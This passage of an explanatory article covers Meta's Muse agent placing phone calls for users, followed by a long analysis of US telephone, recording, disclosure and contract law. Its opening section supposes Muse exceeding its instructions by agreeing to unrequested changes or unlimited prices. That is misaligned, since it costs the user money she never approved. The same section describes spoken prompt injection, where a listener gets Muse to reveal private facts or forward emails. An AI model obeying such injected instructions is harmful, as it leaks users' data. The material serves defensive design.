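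A hostile listener could also give the agent instructions. This would be a spoken form of prompt injection, an attack in which someone puts instructions into material an agent takes in so that the model follows them as if they came from its user. Sheasha says Meta trained its model to be aware of such attacks, but also designed Muse on the assumption that some would succeed.

Meta has a design rule for this problem, the Agents Rule of Two. An agent that works without supervision should have at most two of three properties: exposure to material from untrusted sources, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate with the outside world. A call to an insurer involves all three, because Muse listens to a stranger, knows private facts and can repeat them. The rule therefore requires supervision, such as human approval. One approval before dialling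 probably isn't enough, since the stranger hasn't spoken yet.

The strongest safeguard is to limit the information the calling software receives. If Muse passed only the four facts about the windscreen claim to a separate program that made the call, nobody on the line could get that program to reveal a medical appointment. Calls through Bland may already work roughly like this, as long as Muse passes on only what the call requires.

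The transcript also carries a smaller risk. Muse can read it after the call, so if the listener asked for some emails to be forwarded, that instruction could reach an agent with access to the user's inbox. Sentinel should help, because it was built to check actions such as sending an email. The user shouldn't approve an email she didn't ask for just because it appears to follow from a call.

### Agreeing to the wrong thing

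An agent can also harm the user by accepting a bad offer. Suppose the user asks Muse to lower her insurance bill, and the insurer's employee offers to take $15 a month off if she raises her deductible, the part of each claim she pays herself, from $500 to $1,500. Muse might well accept, because the offer lowers her bill. The change would save her $180 a year but add $1,000 to what she pays on her next claim of $1,500 or more. She would come out ahead only if she went more than five and a half years without such a claim.

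Sentinel might have nothing to block in this case, because Muse has sent no email and made no payment, and the employee makes the change in the insurer's own system. Meta's examples of actions that need the user's approval don't include spoken agreements.

The simplest safeguard is to tell Muse to collect offers and accept nothing. Muse can ask the insurer for written terms, which the user can read before she replies. If she wants Muse to agree to something on the phone, she should set exact limits, such as a lower price with no other change to the policy. She should also read the transcript the same day, since a summary might include only the lower bill.

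Sheasha concedes that Muse "can and will still make mistakes", although Meta expects its safety systems to make them rarer and less harmful. Whether Muse's agreement to a change binds the user is a legal question. Even if it doesn't, the user may have to spend hours on hold to get the change reversed.

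## What does US law require of a call made by AI?

US law lets an AI assistant phone a shop's landline without permission, but it generally requires consent before an artificial voice calls a mobile phone. The caller has to give a name, though no federal rule requires it to disclose that it is an AI. Congress and the states wrote most of these rules to protect consumers from companies, so they are hard to apply when a consumer's software phones a company.

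### Does an AI voice count as artificial?

The main federal law is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA). Its text, published on govinfo, bars using an autodialer "or an artificial or prerecorded voice" to call mobile numbers, except in emergencies or when the person called has expressly consented beforehand.

The TCPA doesn't define an artificial voice. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which enforces the law, issued a declaratory ruling on the question in February 2024. *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) confirmed that the restrictions cover AI-generated voices. The FCC also refused to exempt software that does the work of a live agent, which is a fair description of Muse.

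As the law firm Wiley pointed out in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), the FCC's ruling treats AI voices like other artificial voices, which callers may use subject to restrictions. The headline of the FCC's press release, "FCC Makes AI-Generated Voices in Robocalls Illegal", overstates the ruling.

There is some disagreement about whether an AI voice alone makes a call a robocall. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) says that a call with an AI voice is legally a robocall only if the caller also uses an autodialer, meaning equipment that stores or produces numbers with a random or sequential number generator and dials them. Muse phones a particular business for a particular task, so on this view the TCPA would hardly affect it.

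But the law covers calls that use an autodialer "or" an artificial voice, so an artificial voice should be enough on its own. The Supreme Court read it this way in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), which Meta won when it was still called Facebook. The court adopted a narrow definition of an autodialer, and noted that its decision did not affect the separate ban on artificial voices.

### Which phones does the rule protect?

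| Line that Muse might call | Does an artificial voice need consent? |
|---|---|
| A shop's ordinary landline | No |
| A sole trader's mobile phone | Yes |
| A home landline that a trader also uses for work | Usually not, if the call advertises nothing |
| An emergency line at a hospital or doctor's office | Yes, except in an emergency |
| A patient's room in a hospital or care home | Yes, except in an emergency |
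| A company's toll-free number | Possibly |

Legal protection depends on the type of line, not on how the owner uses it. A florist who answers the shop's landline has no right under the TCPA to refuse AI calls in advance. If she takes orders on her mobile, she can sue for $500 over a call she didn't consent to, or up to $1,500 if the caller knowingly broke the law. The Congressional Research Service notes that businesses are protected from automated calls mainly on their mobiles.

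The toll-free entry comes from a phrase in the TCPA that also covers any service for which the called party pays for the call. Read literally, the rule might apply to calls to an insurer's toll-free number, because the insurer pays for them. But an insurer that prints the number on its customers' cards would struggle to show that it hadn't agreed to their calls.

Meta restricts Muse to calling businesses, but Muse can still end up calling mobiles, because a plumber's listed number, for example, is often a mobile. US mobile and landline numbers look the same, and people can move a number from one to the other. Meta could check the type of line before each call, but it doesn't seem to have said whether it does.

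The type of consent required depends on the purpose of the call. The FCC's rules, published on eCFR, require written consent for telemarketing with an artificial voice. Someone who asks Muse to find a plumber is trying to buy, not sell, so spoken consent should be enough. Keverenge reports that Grok Bot calls private individuals only if they have agreed to it. The consent requirement may explain this, since most of them would answer on a mobile.

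### Do courts still have to follow the FCC?

In June 2025, the Supreme Court held six to three in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* that trial courts in lawsuits under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act are not bound by the FCC's reading of the law. They must interpret it for themselves, giving the agency's view appropriate respect. A chiropractic practice had sued over unwanted faxes, and the lower court had treated as binding the FCC's decision that the Act didn't cover faxes received through an online service.

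Courts soon began to disagree with the FCC and with each other. In July 2025, a federal court in Illinois decided, contrary to the FCC's view, that a text message is not a "telephone call" under the do-not-call part of the TCPA. The same month, a federal court in Oregon decided that it is.

A court could therefore reject the 2024 ruling on AI voices. The best argument for rejecting it is that Congress in 1991 was thinking of machines that played a message and couldn't listen, whereas Muse can answer questions and accept a refusal. But a voice made by a computer is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word, which seems the stronger argument. A company that built its calling feature on the assumption that it isn't would be taking a large risk.

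The ruling still stands in late 2026. In September, the FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026) invited comments on a request from Club for Growth, a conservative group, to let callers use artificial voices, including AI ones, for noncommercial political calls to mobiles without consent. Swenson (2026), in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*, reported that the FCC could rule as early as late October, but it is unclear whether it did. Such a waiver wouldn't cover a call Muse makes to book a plumber, because that call isn't political.

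### What became of the proposal to make AI callers say so?

In August 2024, the FCC proposed to go further than its February ruling. *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) would have required callers using AI-generated voices to disclose this at the start of each call. When asking people for consent to automated calls, callers would also have had to say that these might include calls made with AI.

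The proposed definition of an AI-generated call was broad enough to cover Muse's calls. It included any outbound call that uses computational technology, such as a large language model, to produce a voice and communicate with the person called. It excluded software that answers calls, so a restaurant's AI receptionist would not have had to tell callers, including Muse, that it was an AI.

EPIC supported both explicit consent and disclosure during the call, and warned of dangers from interactive calls as well as cloned voices. The FCC asked whether disclosure would add much to the existing rule, and whether a special tone could serve the same purpose. A tone would be quick, but few people would know what it meant.

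The proposal would also have let people with speech or hearing disabilities make calls with an artificial voice without meeting the TCPA's consent and identification requirements, as long as the calls contained no advertising. This exemption could have helped some of Muse's users, including deaf people who may need an agent to make phone calls for them.

The FCC doesn't seem to have adopted any of this. In May 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that a pending bill, the QUIET Act, would require disclosure of AI. Wiley's *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes*, an alert from November 2026, lists new rules on opting out of calls and on fraud alerts from banks, but none on disclosing AI.

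An older rule still requires artificial-voice messages to identify the person or company responsible for the call at the beginning, and to give a contact number. It covers all such messages, so it appears to apply even when Muse calls a landline and needs no consent. "I'm calling for Dana Reyes" would probably meet the identification requirement without disclosing that the caller is an AI.

### Do state laws fill the gap?

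Several states require some disclosure of AI, but the best-known laws protect customers from businesses. Muse usually speaks for the customer.

| Law | What it requires | Does it cover Muse calling a business? |
|---|---|---|
| California's bot law, passed in 2018 | Bars the use of a bot online "with the intent to mislead the other person about its artificial identity" in order to drive a sale or sway a vote | Probably not, since it concerns websites and apps |
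| Utah's AI disclosure law, passed in 2024 and amended in 2025 | A supplier that uses generative AI with someone in connection with a consumer transaction must say so if clearly asked | Probably not, since the user is the customer |
| Maine's chatbot law, passed in 2025 | Bars the use of computer technology to trade "with a consumer" in a way that could pass for human, unless there is a clear notice | No, since the business is not the consumer |

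A plumber in Utah who asked Muse whether it was human could argue that Utah's law applies to the call. A plumbing job is a consumer transaction, and Meta regularly sells things to consumers, so Meta could count as a supplier using AI to talk to the plumber in connection with that transaction. This would be an odd use of the law, and Muse can avoid the legal question by answering truthfully.

California also has a law specifically on phone calls. Since 2025, a company that uses automatic equipment to play a recorded message must first have a live person announce the call, and the announcement must mention any artificial voice in the recording. Muse generates its sentences during the conversation, so it isn't clear that it plays a recorded message. If a court decided that it does, a person would need to start each call.

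It isn't known whether Muse identifies itself as an AI at the start of a call. The insurer that hung up in September knew the caller was an AI, but Meta doesn't seem to have published Muse's opening words. Meta may have chosen to have Muse say it is an AI, as Google did with Duplex after the dispute over it, even though some businesses hang up.

### Can Muse record or transcribe the call?

Federal law and most states, including Texas, allow a call to be recorded if one party consents. California and roughly a dozen other states generally require everyone on the call to consent.

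It's unclear how even the simpler rule applies to Muse, because its user isn't on the line and software can't consent. A court would probably treat the user as a party who speaks through Muse, or treat Meta as the party, and either could consent.

California has two relevant recording rules. One covers confidential conversations on any phone, and the other covers calls that involve a mobile or cordless phone, even if the conversation isn't confidential. Someone discussing the price of a tap may therefore have more protection on a mobile than on a landline. However, the mobile rule lists the kinds of phone it covers at each end of the call, and a computer in Meta's cloud isn't clearly one of them.

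Transcription is harder to classify than recording. Muse gives its user a transcript, which it could produce without saving any sound. California separately bars outsiders from secretly reading or learning the contents of a call in progress. It is unclear whether an AI company that processes the words as people speak counts as an outsider.

*Ambriz v. Google*, a federal case in California, concerned this kind of live processing. When people phoned companies such as Verizon, Google's software monitored the calls, transcribed them and suggested replies to the companies' staff. Google argued that it was only a tool of those companies, like a tape recorder. In February 2025 the court refused to dismiss the case because Google was allegedly capable of using the calls for its own purposes, such as training its models. At that stage, the plaintiffs did not have to show that Google had done so.

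Other judges have asked whether the company actually used the data, which makes it easier for a software company to defend itself. Meta's training policy would matter under the stricter test in *Ambriz*. Meta lets users opt out of training, so it can presumably train on at least some of what other users do with Muse.

Muse's calls differ from Google's because a plumber who talks to Muse is speaking to the software itself, whereas Verizon's customers thought they were talking only to Verizon. It is therefore hard to argue that Muse intercepts what the plumber says. But this argument is strongest if Muse has said that it is an AI. A plumber who thought he was talking to a customer's wife could reasonably complain that he didn't know a technology company was receiving every word.

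### Who is the legal caller, the user or Meta?

The TCPA applies to whoever "makes" the call. In 2015 the FCC said that who makes a call depends on who took the steps necessary to place it, and on whether someone else was so involved that they should count as having made it. TextMe users chose whom to invite and pressed a button to send the messages, so the FCC considered the users the senders. Glide sent invitations to a user's contacts automatically, so the FCC considered Glide the sender.

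Muse falls between the two. As with TextMe, the user decides whether to make a call and for what purpose. But Meta's software may choose the business, and it dials and composes every sentence. A user who names a restaurant and approves the call looks more like the caller than one who asks Muse to call several businesses for quotes. A user who has Muse call through Bland on a paid plan also looks more like the caller, because she has her own phone number and a separate account.

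Muse's terms bar users from making bulk calls without the consent the law requires, which suggests that Meta expects users to obtain that consent. At least some companies that sell calling software go further and name the customer as the legal caller. Such terms bind only the company and its customer, so a plumber who never agreed to them can still sue Meta. Even a single call can violate the TCPA.

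Meta may find it hard to choose its defence. If it says that the user makes the call, it has a good answer to a TCPA claim, but it looks more like an outsider listening to the user's conversation, which strengthens a claim of interception. Saying that Meta itself is the party talking to the plumber has the opposite effect on both claims.

### Does a promise made by Muse bind the user?

A user is probably bound by an agreement Muse makes on a call if the user told Muse to make that kind of agreement. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract isn't invalid merely because an "electronic agent" helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person who would be bound. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which Texas, California and nearly all other states have adopted, allows an electronic agent and an individual to form a contract even if nobody reviews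 what the software does.

The law treats an electronic agent more like a tool than like an agent in the older legal sense, who must be a person. If a user has Muse accept a price, the acceptance is hers, just as if she had accepted by letter.

The difficult cases arise when Muse exceeds its instructions. The user could argue that she isn't responsible for an agreement she had forbidden Muse to make. The business could reply that she chose to use Muse and that the business had no way of knowing her limits. The business seems to have the better argument when the deal looks normal. But if Muse agreed to pay $4,000 for a haircut, the salon would have to know that something had gone wrong, and courts can release people from agreements made by mistake if the other side should have noticed the mistake.

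These laws also might not apply to a phone call, because they were written with websites and electronic records in mind. That may not matter much, since ordinary contract law enforces many spoken agreements and a court could attribute Muse's words to its user without relying on either act.

### A call from Texas to a California plumber

Suppose Dana Reyes lives in Austin and her mother's water heater in Fresno is leaking. Dana asks Muse to book a plumber for no more than $250. Muse finds Luis, who works alone and lists his mobile number on his website.

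**May Muse call him?** Calling Luis's mobile with an artificial voice requires his consent. The FCC has held since 1992 that people who knowingly give out their number have in effect invited calls to it, unless they say otherwise. Luis published his number so that customers would call about plumbing, and Muse is calling about plumbing. He could argue that he invited calls from customers, not machines. Dana and Meta probably have the better case, though it would be weaker if Muse had taken the number from a database Luis didn't know about.

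Damages for one call would be only $500 to $1,500. Meta faces the larger risk, since a lawsuit on behalf of many tradespeople could seek damages for all the calls they received. For 100,000 calls without consent, the minimum would be $50 million.

**What will Luis see and hear?** Showing Dana's number instead of Muse's own isn't illegal spoofing, because that requires an intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. But phone companies now sign calls to show how sure they are that the caller may use the number. Calls without full verification are more likely to be labelled as spam or not get through, according to the Congressional Research Service. Once Luis answers, Muse should say that it is calling for Dana and give a contact number. Probably no law requires it to add that it is an AI.

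**Which state's recording law applies?** Muse should follow California law. Dana is in Texas, which requires only one party's consent to record a call, but Luis is in California, which requires everyone's. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), California's Supreme Court applied the state's rule to a firm that recorded calls with Californians from its office in Georgia. Luis could claim $5,000 for each violation. Muse could remove most of the risk with one sentence at the start, saying that it is an AI and that it records or transcribes the call. If Luis carries on talking, he has in effect agreed.

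**Is there a deal?** Luis offers to come at ten the next morning for $180, and Muse accepts. That is within Dana's $250 limit, so she should expect to pay. If Muse had accepted $400, Luis could still argue that Dana owed it, because $400 is a plausible price for a plumber and he didn't know about her limit. If the heater turns out to need an $1,800 replacement, Muse's spoken agreement shouldn't be enough to bind Dana, because California requires a written contract for most home improvement work above $500.

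**What if Luis says never to call again?** Under rules that took effect on 25 November 2026, a caller can require people to opt out in one particular way, such as through a website or by pressing a key, if it clearly tells them so. Otherwise it must accept any reasonable request, according to Wiley's *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes*. So unless Muse has told Luis to use another method, a request made on the phone should count. If Dana is the legal caller, the request stops only Dana's calls, but if Meta is, Muse may have to stop calling Luis for any of its users.
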